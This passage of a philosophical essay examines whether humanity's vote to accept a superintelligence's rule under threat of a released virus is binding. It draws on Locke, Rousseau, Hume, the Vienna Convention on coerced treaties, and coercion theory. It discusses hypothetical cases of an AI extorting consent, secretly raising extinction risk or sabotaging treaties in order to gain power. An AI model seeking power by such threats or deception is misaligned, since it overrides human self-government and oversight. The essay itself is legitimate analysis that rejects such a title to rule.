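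Locke also holds that promises bind the strong, and even God. He argues that a conqueror's grants would be a mockery if he could give someone land forever and take it back the next day. On Locke's view, a superintelligence that broke its own charter would wrong its subjects, even if nobody could stop it. Hobbes, by contrast, thought that a sovereign could not wrong its subjects.

### Rousseau on prudence and one-sided bargains

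Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* (1762) that strength does not create a right. Force is a physical power, and yielding to it is an act of necessity or at most of prudence, so he cannot see how it could become a duty. If strength did create a right, the right would pass to whoever became stronger, and anyone who could disobey safely would be entitled to do so. Such a right would last only as long as the force did, so calling it a right would add nothing. A traveler surprised by a brigand has to give up his purse, but Rousseau implies that he would not be bound in conscience to hand it over if he could keep it.

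An airline that has found a way around the superintelligence's controls on flights is in the same position as that traveler. If the system's only claim to obedience is that it can stop planes, the airline does nothing wrong by flying. Perfect enforcement wouldn't create a duty to obey, so it wouldn't help a defender of the system to reply that its power will never fail. That would only mean that nobody is ever in the airline's position, where the duty could be tested.

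Hobbes could accept most of this, since he thought the conqueror's right came from the covenant rather than the victory. Rousseau therefore attacks the covenant as well. Grotius and others had argued that a victor may kill the people he has defeated, so they can give up their liberty in exchange for their lives, and both sides gain. Rousseau replies that war is a relation between states. Once soldiers lay down their arms they are merely men again, and nobody has a right to kill them, so the victor gives them nothing by sparing their lives. Likewise, the AI in case A has no right to release the virus, so it gives people nothing in return for their obedience when it offers not to. Rousseau imagines a master proposing an agreement wholly at the other party's expense, which both will keep for as long as the master likes. He thinks such an agreement leaves the two sides at war.

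Rousseau also has an objection that could count against a ruler that had never threatened anyone. If one party has absolute authority and the other owes unlimited obedience, the ruler owes the subject nothing, because someone who belongs entirely to a master has no rights against him. Rousseau concludes that nothing has been exchanged, so there is no valid agreement. He grants that a despot may provide peace, but replies that people can live peacefully in a dungeon too. His objection is to total submission, though, and the system in the story has final authority over only certain matters, such as laboratories and the use of force.

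Rousseau also asks how a hundred people who want a master can vote on behalf of ten who do not. He answers that majority rule is itself a convention, which everyone must have accepted at least once. Brazilians may have accepted it for Brazil, but humanity has never agreed to let a majority of the planet choose its ruler. Parents also cannot give away their children's liberty, so an absolute government could be legitimate only if each generation could accept or reject it, and Rousseau points out that it would then no longer be absolute.

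### Hume's sleeping passenger

Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory or traveling on its roads. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), asks whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave. He says we might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, though he would drown if he left.

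According to lecture notes from Pomona College, the example assumes that consent is valid only if the alternative is not catastrophic. That principle would invalidate the vote in all four cases. It would apply even in case C, because the captain did not create the danger that the sea poses to the passenger.

But according to the notes, Hume himself had supplied a counterexample. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he says that a dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon a reasonable fee is bound to pay it. The wounded man's alternative is as bad as the passenger's. Hume thinks the man's promise is not very different in itself from a promise to a robber, and that people judge the two differently because of the public interest. Holding patients to their promises gives surgeons a reason to treat them, whereas holding victims to theirs would encourage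 robbery.

According to the notes, Hume was not entirely consistent. A narrower reading of his ship example avoids most of the inconsistency. The captain infers the passenger's consent from his still being aboard, but the passenger has promised nothing and would be aboard whether he consented or not. The wounded man, by contrast, made an explicit promise. If this reading is right, the lack of a tolerable alternative prevents mere staying from counting as consent, but a separate argument would be needed to show that it also invalidates an explicit promise.

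In 1976 the philosopher A. John Simmons proposed a similar rule for tacit consent, with five conditions quoted by IAPSS, an association of political science students. They include a definite period for objections and a reasonably easy way to make them. The last condition is that dissent must not have extremely bad consequences for the person who dissents. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that tacit consent requires a clear choice made without coercion.

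The people who voted yes in the story are more like the patient, because they expressed their agreement. Each of them could also have safely voted no, since one vote would almost certainly not have changed the result, but humanity as a whole could not safely refuse. People who didn't vote, and people born later, are like the passenger. They cannot leave a system that governs the whole planet, so staying is no evidence that they accept it, although Hobbes would have counted staying as submission.

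A lack of protest would not show consent either. Hume imagines a usurper who controls a country so tightly for a dozen years that nobody even murmurs against him. The people still hate him and rejoice when their old prince returns. A superintelligence skilled at preventing unrest might make its subjects look equally content.

### Fear of a danger and fear of a person

Neither Locke nor Rousseau has to claim that fear invalidates agreements, so Hobbes's point that ordinary governments also rest on fear doesn't defeat them. Rousseau's own social contract begins with fear of a shared danger. People unite because they face obstacles so great that the human race "would perish" if it did not change its way of life. A conqueror, by contrast, makes the threat himself to get the promise, so he is trying to profit from his own wrong. Rousseau can therefore reject the conqueror's title and keep his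 own contract.

A defender of Hobbes could turn to history instead. Hume says that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation, and that even in the English Revolution of 1688, a majority among seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. If Locke is right about conquest, most governments had no right to rule when they began, and many may not have one now. Locke accepts much of this, and says that no government has a right to obedience from people who have not freely consented to it. Hume finds this conclusion so strange that he thinks authority must usually have some basis other than consent. His argument is a serious problem for Locke, but it doesn't help Hobbes much, because if governments founded by conquest can become legitimate without consent, their legitimacy doesn't come from the promises that conquerors extorted.

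Surrender is a harder example for Locke. Another set of notes from Pomona College raises the problem that if Hobbes's covenant with a conqueror is invalid, a defeated army's surrender may be invalid too. But soldiers who surrender usually promise only to stop fighting, and that promise can bind them without obliging them to obey the enemy for life. A superintelligence that threatened humanity might therefore be able to hold people to a truce, but it would need a further argument to establish a right to rule.

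Luban's doubt about any clear line between free and forced bargains also challenges Locke. In his interview with Collin, Luban describes the theories of coercion that Friedrich Hayek and Robert Nozick developed in the 1960s as "neo-Lockean". He says they try to separate free from coerced action so neatly that everyday economic life looks morally innocuous, and he is not persuaded. His doubt is reasonable when an employer offers low wages to people with no other work, but much less so when someone threatens to release a plague, since almost any account of wrongful force would include that threat.

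### The four cases

In case B, the directors of the company are robbers with an unusually powerful weapon. If political leaders have taken over the system and make the threat instead, Locke's remark about the crown applies to them, and they gain no authority from the vote.

Being a machine would not give the AI in case A a right to rule, even if it meant that the AI, like a flood, could not be a robber. It is hard to see how something that cannot act rightly or wrongly could have authority over anyone. If the AI can act rightly or wrongly, then it does wrong by threatening billions of people, and Locke's argument applies.

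People in cases A and B may still have been right to vote yes. Rousseau says that, if we consider only force, a people does well to obey when it has to and does still better to throw off the yoke when it can. The voters could accept the AI's rule to save their lives, then disable the system as soon as they safely could, without breaking a binding promise.

Locke's argument about extortion has little bearing on case C. If the virus came from bats, nobody has wronged the voters. If a cult made it, the cult has wronged everyone, but the voters make their promise to the AI. The AI is innocent in both versions, so the voters cannot say that it extorted their agreement.

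It doesn't follow that they consented freely. Locke says elsewhere in the chapter that people under a government imposed by force cannot be supposed to have freely consented until they have "a full state of liberty" to choose their government and governors. At the least, they need laws that they or their representatives have freely accepted, and property that nobody can take without their consent. A vote with only one candidate, where the alternative is extinction, doesn't seem like full liberty. But Locke is writing about people who lost that liberty to a conqueror, and he doesn't say whether a natural danger could also take it away.

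Rousseau's theory has clearer implications for case C. The people in his social contract also face extinction, but they give their power to the whole community, of which each of them is a member. He argues that such a people cannot submit to another sovereign, because doing so would destroy the agreement that made it a people. Humanity could therefore unite against the virus and perhaps use the AI to carry out its decisions, but it could not make the AI its ruler, even if the AI was innocent and the danger was real.

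Rost raises a related objection based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree if someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not that person uses it. Even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate its subjects if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. Rost thinks better institutions could not solve this problem if the gap in ability between people and the AI were permanent. The objection would apply even if people had accepted the AI's rule without fear.

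Case D is harder for Locke. He says that someone who quietly injures another by fraud, and then uses force to avoid making reparation, is no better than someone who used force from the beginning. The company that sold the cult its software probably owes the world some reparation, and if that includes the AI's help, the company has no right to demand political power in exchange. But the company is withholding help rather than attacking anyone, and Locke doesn't say whether that counts as force. If its guards fought off officials who came to take control of the system and stop the virus, the company would be much closer to Locke's robber.

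## Treaty law: an agreement procured by unlawful force is void

Locke argued that a deed extorted by a robber gives the robber no title, but for more than two centuries most international lawyers did not apply this conclusion to states. A king who signed away a province because an enemy army stood outside his capital lost it. Under modern law the treaty would be void and he would keep title to the province. Governments have operated under both rules, so their experience is some guide to what happens when forced promises stop being binding.

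### When forced treaties were binding

Grotius thought that a ruler who extorted something in an unjust war could not keep it with a safe conscience. But Rasmussen explains in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars* (Yale Law Journal, 2025) that Grotius saw this as a moral defect, not a legal one. He presumed that a war was lawful if a legitimate sovereign declared and waged it, so the treaty that ended it was legally valid. Samuel Pufendorf likewise denied that a state could escape a peace treaty by claiming it had agreed out of fear.

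Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui gave the practical reason for holding a defeated ruler to his promise in the eighteenth century. A king who has beaten his neighbor can accept a province and go home, or keep marching. If the neighbor's promise is worthless, the king gains nothing by negotiating, and neither side can hope for a "solid peace" except by destroying the other.

Strong states relied heavily on this rule. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided all of Poland by treaty. European powers threatened China with invasion and obtained trading privileges and control of more than a hundred ports. Lawyers at the time regarded these treaties as lawful.

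They made one exception, for threats against the person who signed. Yáñez-Barnuevo (2022), in *La nulidad de los tratados impuestos mediante coacción ilícita, en perspectiva histórica*, finds the distinction illogical. A state could get a valid treaty by threatening to burn a country, but not by threatening to beat its ambassador. He adds that the distinction came mainly from textbooks, with little evidence of what governments did.

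Some lawyers rejected it, particularly in Spain and Latin America. Antonio Riquelme wrote in 1849 that treaties imposed by force are void. By force he meant only extraordinary violence, such as a treacherous invasion or the imprisonment of a king, because almost every treaty involves some pressure. Yáñez-Barnuevo suspects Riquelme was thinking of Napoleon, who in 1808 held the Spanish king and his son in France until they gave up the crown.

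### How the rule changed

The old rule depended on war being a lawful way to settle disputes. States renounced war as an instrument of national policy in the Pact of Paris of 1928, which sixty-two countries eventually ratified. If a state may not attack its neighbor, it is hard to see how an attack could give the state rights.

Japan tested this in 1931, when it occupied the Chinese region of Manchuria and turned it into a puppet state. The League of Nations could not organize a military response. In January 1932 the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognize any treaty or situation brought about by breaching the Pact. Two months later the League's Assembly declared that its members had a duty to do the same. Non-recognition denied Japan a legal title that other countries accepted, but it did not get Japan out of Manchuria.

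At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Czechoslovakia should give its Sudetenland region to Germany, and Czechoslovakia accepted under protest. Within six months Germany had taken control of Prague as well. Rasmussen says that international lawyers learned two lessons from this. A powerful state could use negotiations to turn a military advantage into legal rights without fighting, and a weaker state might give up territory and still not get peace. The second lesson directly challenges Burlamaqui.

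The United Nations Charter of 1945 banned the threat or use of force between states, and judges soon began to draw conclusions about the validity of treaties. In 1956 two Dutch tribunals treated a German-Czechoslovak treaty on nationality as void because it had followed from the Munich Agreement of 1938.

The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, then had to decide whether a general convention should make treaties procured by unlawful force void or voidable. Humphrey Waldock, who was drafting the text, wanted them to be voidable, like most contracts signed under duress, so that the coerced state could choose whether to keep the treaty. According to Yáñez-Barnuevo, most members objected that the victim might still be under the same pressure when it chose, and that the whole international community had an interest in the outcome. They decided that the treaty should be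 void whatever the victim did later. Representatives of 103 countries debated the draft in Vienna in 1968 and 1969, and the rule became Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

### President Hácha and the two kinds of threat

In March 1939 Hitler summoned the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, to a night meeting in Berlin. *Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a legal commentary on Article 51 of the Convention, quotes the French ambassador's account of it. German ministers chased Hácha and his foreign minister around a table, pushed the documents in front of them and put pens in their hands. Hitler also threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha signed, and Bohemia and Moravia became a German protectorate.

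Article 51 deals with the threats to Hácha himself. In the text printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), a state's consent has no legal effect if someone procured it by threatening the state's representative. According to the commentary, this covers only threats to the representative as a private person, such as harm to his body, family, reputation or career. A president who signs to save his own life is no longer acting for his country, so the country has not consented, no matter who threatened him.

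The threat to bomb Prague falls under Article 52. A president who signs to save his capital may be doing what his office requires, so it is harder to say that his country has not consented. The commentary therefore explains Article 51 by the lack of the state's free consent, but Article 52 as a penalty for unlawful force.

Article 51 requires a threat directed at the representative. Voters in case A, where the AI threatens to release the virus, fear for their own children as well as for their country, but the AI has threatened everybody. The article would apply more clearly if the AI also blackmailed members of the parliaments that ratify the vote, though how many is unclear. The commentary discusses the partitions of Poland, when foreign soldiers surrounded the assembly as it voted, and suggests only that some minimum share of the members must have been under threat.

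### The four parts of Article 52

Article 52 makes a treaty void if its conclusion "has been procured by" a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. Rasmussen divides this rule into force, unlawfulness, causation and voidness.

Force here means armed force. At the Vienna conference, the Soviet bloc and many poorer countries wanted to include economic and political pressure, and most of the industrialized democracies opposed them. They compromised on a narrow article and a separate, nonbinding declaration that condemns other kinds of pressure. An unlawful threat of force is enough to void a treaty, even without an attack, and a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful.

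Force is lawful under the Charter if a state uses it in necessary and proportionate self-defense or if the UN Security Council authorizes it. An invaded country may therefore impose terms on the invader. Article 75 preserves obligations that measures conforming to the Charter impose on an aggressor state. For example, Rasmussen thinks that a victorious Ukraine could validly require Russia to disarm and pay reparations, but that Russia could not validly require the same of Ukraine. A defender that goes beyond lawful self-defense risks losing the protection of Article 75.

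The Security Council exception could matter a good deal in case C, where the AI and its makers had no part in the danger. The system needs authority everywhere, so suppose one small country refuses to join and the Council authorizes an invasion. If the country signs a treaty to stop the invasion, Article 52 does not make the treaty void, even though the country's people may be as frightened as the voters in case A. Rasmussen thinks the Council can also validate a coerced agreement afterwards, but other scholars dispute this. Even the Council cannot validate a treaty whose content breaks one of the few norms that no state may set aside, such as the ban on annexing territory by force. Giving a machine control of a country's police and borders might break such a norm, but the comparison with annexation is untested.

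Rasmussen argues that force does not procure a treaty merely because the treaty would not have existed without it. The connection has to be fairly direct. He imagines two states that fight to a stalemate, withdraw their armies and much later settle the disputed border on terms that suit them both. The war is part of the reason they negotiated, but it did not procure the treaty. A long ceasefire can therefore weaken the connection, which also matters for whether people could accept a coerced arrangement later. In case A the connection is very direct, because the AI states its terms when it makes the threat.

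When a treaty is void, none of its provisions have legal force. Under Article 69, the coerced state, but not the coercer, can demand that the other side restore the earlier situation as far as possible. Duties that exist independently of the treaty remain, including the aggressor's duty to stop fighting. By analogy, declaring the vote in case A void would not free the AI to release the virus, if it has any duties at all.

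The Convention is less clear about who decides that a treaty is void. It sets out a procedure in which the parties notify each other and may go to a conciliation commission, but the commission can only make recommendations. If a treaty were void only after that procedure had succeeded, the coercer could prevent that by refusing to cooperate. Rasmussen proposes that other states be allowed to refuse recognition immediately, but be required to refuse it only after a court or similar body has ruled on the treaty.

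### What states have done since 1945

Rasmussen examined 55 peace agreements from 41 conflicts, from the treaties that ended the Second World War to 2023. He started with the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list of wars that stops in 2007, and added 22 conflicts missing from it. For each conflict, he looked for a written agreement between the governments, first in the UN's treaty collection and then elsewhere. An official body had identified unlawful force in 22 of the 55 cases. He judged force plausibly unlawful in another 24, based on who first used it outside their own borders and whether they were credibly defending their own territory.

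Control of territory changed in 38 of the 55 cases, but legal title changed in only 24. A boundary commission or a later adjudication decided title in 12 of those 24. Five were settlements with the defeated Axis powers, and four gave sovereignty to newly independent states. In the other three, existing states transferred territory directly by treaty, and Rasmussen thinks all three are unusual. For example, Iraq gave in to Iran's claims in 1990, two years after their fighting stopped, because it wanted to concentrate on Kuwait.

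He finds only three cases in the whole set where a victim even arguably ceded legal title to an aggressor. Concessions about armies or domestic politics appear in 24 agreements, but they arguably favor the side that broke the law in only four. These include the protocol that the Soviet Union forced on Czechoslovakia after invading it in 1968, and the two Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015 between Russia and Ukraine.

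These results fit the view that states now avoid the kind of treaty that Article 52 forbids, but they do not show that the article is the reason. Wars of conquest became rarer over the same period, probably for several reasons, and Rasmussen says his study is only descriptive. He also left out every conflict that ended without a written agreement, so his data omit any conqueror who kept the land without asking for a signature. In 14 of the cases he did include, land changed hands without any change in legal title, so the rule may be better at denying conquerors a right to territory than at getting them to leave.

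By the time Rasmussen wrote, no international body had annulled any of the peace agreements in his set under Article 52, and no state party had requested an annulment. He attributes this largely to the small number of such treaties. Without such a case, nobody knows how well the rule would work against a powerful state that insisted on its treaty.

One obstacle would be proving coercion. In 1961 Britain stopped objecting to a 12-mile fishing zone around Iceland. In return, Iceland promised to give notice of any further extension and to let the UN's main court, the International Court of Justice, settle disputes about it. Iceland later claimed 50 miles, and Britain sued. Iceland wrote that the agreement had ended and refused to appear, so the Court (1973) reviewed the negotiations from British records. According to those records, Iceland had first proposed arbitration and then agreed to go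 to the Court instead. In its judgment in Germany's parallel case against Iceland, which Rasmussen cites, the Court accepted the rule against coerced treaties but found too little evidence of duress.

If an AI announced its threat to the world, as in case A, the announcement would be sufficient evidence. An AI that had secretly arranged the outbreak would be much harder to challenge, because the evidence might exist only in records it controlled. Its accusers would then be worse off than Iceland.

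In January 1981, the United States made an agreement with Iran to free the Americans whom Iran was holding hostage. Later that month, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Review of Domestic and International Legal Implications of Implementing the Agreement* said there was a "persuasive argument" that Article 52 made the agreement void. The office's next opinion, *Whether the Agreement with Iran Can Be Treated as Void in Part*, added that the United States could not honor some provisions and drop others. A February memorandum, *Legality of U.S.-Iran Hostage Agreement* (1981), concluded that Article 52 did not make the agreement void, and President Reagan kept the agreement.

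The Justice Department lawyers thought that a coerced state may "maintain" a void treaty as long as it maintains the whole treaty. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a void treaty has no legal force, because there should be nothing to maintain. Hersch Lauterpacht, who drafted an early version of the rule, had said that it was irrelevant whether the coerced party later acquiesced. In practice, though, the United States could choose whether to keep the agreement, much as if the agreement had been voidable. It could choose safely because the hostages were home and Iran did not govern the United States.

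### Protecting consent and removing the reward

There are two reasons for refusing to enforce a coerced treaty. One is to protect the state that gave in, because it did not freely accept the terms. The other is to remove the reward for aggression, so that fewer states try it.

Protecting the victim's consent would only require making the treaty voidable. Duress has that effect on contracts in American and English law, in the legal systems of continental Europe and in most of the others that Rasmussen surveys, so the victim is protected but can still keep a bargain that turns out well. Article 52 removes that choice, at least on paper, by making the treaty void, because an aggressor might otherwise hope to frighten its victim into confirming it. The exception for lawful force is also better explained by the wrongfulness of the force than by the victim's lack of free consent, since a defeated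 aggressor signs out of fear and is still bound. This matches Locke's view that what matters is the wrong done to obtain the promise.

The second reason depends on other states. A conqueror may hold a region for decades, but it wants other governments to accept its borders, and they can refuse. Rasmussen points out that refusal by nearly every country hurts a conqueror much more than refusal by half of them. If a superintelligence ruled everywhere, no government outside its control would be left to refuse, and it would have little use for recognition because nobody could challenge its rule. Declaring the agreement void after such a takeover would therefore deter nothing.

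The rule might still deter someone from forcing a vote. The directors in case B, who threaten to release the virus themselves, may want a title that would protect them if they lost control of their AI. They have less reason to stage a vote if everyone knows that courts and governments will treat the result as worthless. An AI that demands a vote presumably also expects to gain something from it, such as less resistance from people who think they have promised to obey. The rule could deter the AI only while it still needed people's cooperation.

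The consent reason holds even when no one can enforce it or state it publicly. If people did not freely give the AI a right to rule, it lacks that right. The Commission's worry about continuing pressure favors making the agreement void rather than voidable, although the consent reason alone might seem to favor letting the people who were wronged decide what to do about it. That worry is much stronger here than it was for states. A conquered country may recover its freedom and then reject the treaty, but people under a permanent ruler might never be able to cancel the agreement safely, so a right to cancel would be of little use to them. If the agreement is void, the AI lacks authority whether or not they act.

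### Agreements the rule does not reach

All this is partly an analogy, because the Convention applies only to treaties between states, and neither an AI nor the company that runs it is a state. Article 52 most closely fits the version of case B in which the leaders of a state control the system and threaten to attack other states until they sign a treaty putting the system in charge.

Under threat from the company's directors or the AI itself, governments might conclude a treaty with one another to set up the AI's rule. Article 52 does not specify who must have used the force, but it relies on a Charter rule about how UN members treat other states, so a threat from a company or a machine probably would not count. Under Article 3 of the Convention, agreements outside the Convention may still have legal force, and rules that exist independently of the Convention may still apply to them. A lawyer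 could therefore argue that coerced agreements with an AI should be void for the same reasons as coerced treaties, but this would extend the law beyond what states have agreed.

The restriction to armed force leaves a larger gap. Releasing a lethal virus is probably close enough to an armed attack for Article 52 to apply. But suppose the system runs most of a country's power grid and hospitals, and offers to keep them working only if the government accepts its rule. Switching them off could kill as many people as bombing Prague would have, but Article 52 would probably not apply, because the states at Vienna addressed economic pressure only in the declaration. They did this as a compromise between blocs, so the limit is poor evidence that such pressure leaves consent intact.

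In case C, if the virus came from bats, nobody has used force, so the article does not apply. It is also unlikely to apply in case D, where the company sold the cult its design software and now offers the only remedy. Selling software is not an armed attack, and withholding a remedy looks more like economic pressure. (Article 49 lets a state escape a treaty that it made because of fraud, but only if another negotiating state committed the fraud.) Even a valid treaty would bind Brazil as a state, and showing that every Brazilian has a duty to obey the AI would take a further argument.

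### Whether voidness prolongs wars

Burlamaqui's argument is still persuasive, because an aggressor that cannot get a valid treaty may keep fighting or demand more, and its victim may have nothing lawful to offer that would stop it. Rasmussen accepts that the rule could prolong some wars in this way. He also cites a scholar who thinks weak states lose more from the rule than strong ones.

Rasmussen replies that a law can forbid the best choice in one case if doing so leads to better results overall. If aggressors expect to gain less from treaties, fewer of them will start wars. He adds that the rule still lets the parties agree to a ceasefire without settling who owns the land, as India and Pakistan have done in Kashmir, because the aggressor already had a duty to stop fighting. Concessions also don't reliably bring peace. The Minsk agreements gave Russia more influence in eastern Ukraine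 and time to prepare the full invasion of 2022. He also argues that each exception shows other states that they could get away with breaking the rule, and that states that habitually follow rules come to see their own interests differently.

The reply is fairly convincing for wars between states, where there will be later aggressors to deter. It is weaker when the alternative is extinction, because a rule that works well on average does little for people who would not survive the exception. A ceasefire might also be unavailable, since an AI threatening to release a virus could insist on settling who rules immediately. The lesson of Munich applies less well too, because Hitler went on to seek more territory, whereas an AI with final authority everywhere would have little left to demand.

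But the voters in case A could still do what the AI says without owing it obedience, much as Reagan kept the agreement with Iran. Burlamaqui would object that the AI has no reason to spare people whose promises are worthless. This was a serious worry when a victorious king had to take his army home and trust the other side to keep the peace. A superintelligence that ruled everywhere would not have to withdraw, so it would need people's promises much less.

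## The view that it depends on who made the threat

Article 52 does not distinguish the innocent rescuer in case C from the company in case D, which had sold the cult its design software. Most people would probably feel more bound by an agreement with the rescuer. Some philosophers think this is right because, in their view, fear undermines consent only if the party receiving it is in some way responsible for what people fear. To defend this view, they have to explain what makes a proposal a threat, and what follows when the threat comes from a third party.

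### Threats, offers and baselines

In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing proposals with a baseline, which is what would have happened in the normal and expected course of events. A threat makes refusing worse than the baseline, while an offer makes accepting better than it. A gunman who demands a passerby's wallet is making a threat, even if he describes it as an offer to spare the man's life for forty dollars, because the passerby would normally have kept both his wallet and his life. Most of the focused philosophical work on coercion since then has also started from how a demand changes the victim's situation, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*.

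The word "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every day and one morning promises to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody may beat him at all. Nozick uses the moral baseline here, but he uses the predicted one to call it a threat when a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 also demands a disagreeable task. Morally, the supplier should not be selling the drug, so the addict loses nothing he was due. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* points out this switch. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which gives the answers he wants but does not explain why the recipient's preference should matter.

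The predicted baseline has other problems. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, but he is only making them a poorer offer. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, reports that Harry Frankfurt used this example to argue that such baselines are unstable. A predicted baseline can also shift if a threat lasts long enough. If an AI kept the world in danger for ten years, people would come to expect the danger, and the AI's proposal to end it would start to look like a gift.

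*Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty, 2019) quotes Alan Wertheimer's test, which uses a moral baseline. Under this test, consent is invalid when two conditions hold: the proposer plans to leave the other person worse off than she has a right to be if she refuses, and it is reasonable for her to give in rather than suffer the consequences. The case of the shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down his shop meets both conditions. The patient with a gangrenous leg has no reasonable alternative either, but his consent is valid because the surgeon does not propose to violate his rights.

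American contract law has a similar test in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary that many courts follow. Under section 175, a person can cancel a contract if the other party made an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. *Chapter 10 Real Assent*, a textbook chapter, explains that a supplier who threatens to hold up a shipment unless the buyer pays more has not caused duress if the buyer can get identical goods elsewhere. Under section 176, improper threats include threats to commit a crime. If the resulting exchange is unfair, they can also include threats that work mainly because of the threatener's "prior unfair dealing" (quoted in Open Casebook).

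Cases A and B clearly fail both tests, because releasing a virus is a crime and voters have no reasonable alternative to giving in. In case C, voters have no better alternative, but the AI does not propose to do anything to them that it has no right to do.

### The same proposal from two baselines

The value of the AI's proposal can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of human extinction this century is 2 per cent before anyone starts racing to build superintelligence, and the race raises it to 20 per cent. An AI then proposes to end the race and govern the world, which would lower the risk to 1 per cent.

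The AI's rule reduces the risk by 19 percentage points compared with the 20 per cent that people now face. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 1.52 billion fewer expected deaths. Compared with the 2 per cent they faced before the race, it reduces the risk by 1 point, or 80 million expected deaths. That is still an enormous number, but people might reasonably refuse to give up self-government for that reduction.

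Whether the proposal is a threat also depends on what happens if people refuse. If they do, their risk stays at 20 per cent. If that is the baseline, refusing leaves them no worse off, and the AI has made them an offer. If the baseline is 2 per cent, refusing leaves them 18 percentage points worse off than they should be. But they can hold this against the AI only if it had a duty to them not to raise the risk and raised it anyway.

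If rival states started the race and the AI had no part in it, people have a complaint against those states. Their baseline with the AI is a 20 per cent risk, so its proposal is an offer. If the AI raised the risk, perhaps by secretly sabotaging a treaty that would have ended the race, their baseline with it is the 2 per cent risk they were entitled to. The AI would be taking away 18 points of safety and offering to return them, plus one more, in exchange for consent to its rule. *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch 2024) gives a smaller example. A drug company that charges for a life-saving medicine is not necessarily coercing its customers, but a thief who steals the medicine from a patient and then charges her for its return is coercing her, because the medicine was already hers.

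The moral baseline depends on what the AI ought to do now as well as on what it did before. Suppose it could cut the risk to 3 per cent without governing anyone, by giving every state a reliable way to check that the others had stopped. If this would be easy, the AI might have a duty to do it, and people would then be entitled to that reduction. An AI that refused to help unless it could rule would be proposing to leave them with a risk 17 percentage points higher than it could be, even though it had never raised the risk.

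### When the threat comes from someone else

Suppose a man's brothers threaten to beat him unless he has an operation, and he asks a surgeon who knows nothing about the brothers to perform it. The brothers have wronged the man to get his agreement, and he has no reasonable alternative, but the surgeon does not seem to assault him by operating. Mallary and two colleagues discussed a patient whose husband had pressured her into treatment. They thought her doctor should regard the husband's coercion as a fact about her life, much like the pain that makes another patient agree to an appendectomy.

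Contract law goes some way toward this position. Under section 175, someone can cancel a contract that a third party frightened them into, unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the duress, and gave value or relied on the deal in some significant way. Open Casebook reprints *Zuckerman v. Metropolitan Museum of Art* (2018), which shows how harsh it can be to focus on the other side's conduct. Paul and Alice Leffmann, a German Jewish couple who had fled to Italy, sold a Picasso in 1938 to pay for their escape from there too. Alice's estate later sued the museum that owned the painting. The judge dismissed the case, partly because the buyers had not caused the pressure on the couple. (An appeals court upheld the result because the family had waited too long.)

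Enoch argues that it would be impractical to void every agreement that an injustice leads someone to make, because so many real transactions take place against an unjust background that hardly any would survive. He compares a man who hires a bodyguard because someone is threatening to beat him up with a man whose attacker orders him to pay a bystander. The bodyguard is clearly entitled to his fee. Enoch's explanation is that people always consent to one thing rather than another. The client agrees to pay rather than remain unprotected, but he doesn't agree to pay rather than be free of the threat. Only the attacker owed him freedom from the threat, so the bodyguard can rely on the client's consent.

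Case C resembles the bodyguard case. The voters accept the AI's rule rather than face the virus without protection, and if the AI had no part in the danger, it did not owe them a world without the virus. Nor is anybody punishing them for refusing the AI, since the cult would release its virus for its own reasons and nobody would intend an outbreak that came from bats.

The story would involve real third-party coercion if the cult worshipped the AI and, without the AI asking it to, threatened to release the second virus unless humanity made the AI its ruler. Millum, Dougherty and Owens disagree about whether people's agreement would then be valid.

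In *Consent Under Pressure*, Millum (2013) thinks that consent given under a serious, illegitimate threat is invalid even if the recipient didn't make the threat, because valid consent requires the person with the authority to decide to make the decision herself, and the threat puts somebody else in control. If a coercer makes a woman give a stranger $500, and she asks for it back once she is safe, the stranger should return it even though he did nothing wrong. But Millum thinks the recipient may sometimes act on invalid consent. If a coercer will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo, and the tattoo artist can't prevent the beating any other way, the artist may do as she asks. Going ahead must be a reasonable joint decision, one that the recipient and the victim would each reach if they took the other's point of view as seriously as their own. The recipient must not go ahead if he could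 easily do something else that the victim would prefer.

This would leave the AI with a good deal to try before it took power. Millum suggests that researchers whose volunteer has a threatening husband might pretend to enroll her in their study, and even give her a Band-Aid where a needle would have gone in. Similarly, the AI could announce that it was in charge but keep taking instructions from elected governments until the police caught the cult. If only real rule would satisfy the cult, the AI could perhaps govern until the danger passed. It would still lack valid consent, and people could ask for their government back, like the woman with the $500. But Millum thinks consent is valid when the danger comes from nature, so he would presumably accept the vote in the version of case C with the bats.

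In *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, Kiener (2021) objects that Millum's reasonable joint decision does everything valid consent does. It requires the victim's request, leaves her whatever control she can still have, and lets the artist tattoo her without wronging her, so it may as well count as valid consent. The objection is persuasive for tattoos, where the artist needs only permission, but a ruler's authority also requires that people have a duty to obey.

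Dougherty begins with two cases that are hard to explain by the victim's state of mind alone. A customer gets into a club's VIP area by telling the struggling owner that he will otherwise stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000. Another gets in by threatening to spread false rumors that would cost the club just as much. The owner is equally desperate both times, but his consent is valid only in the first case. Dougherty concludes that duress normally invalidates consent when the victim gives in because of a penalty for refusing and has a legitimate complaint about how that penalty changes the incentives to refuse.

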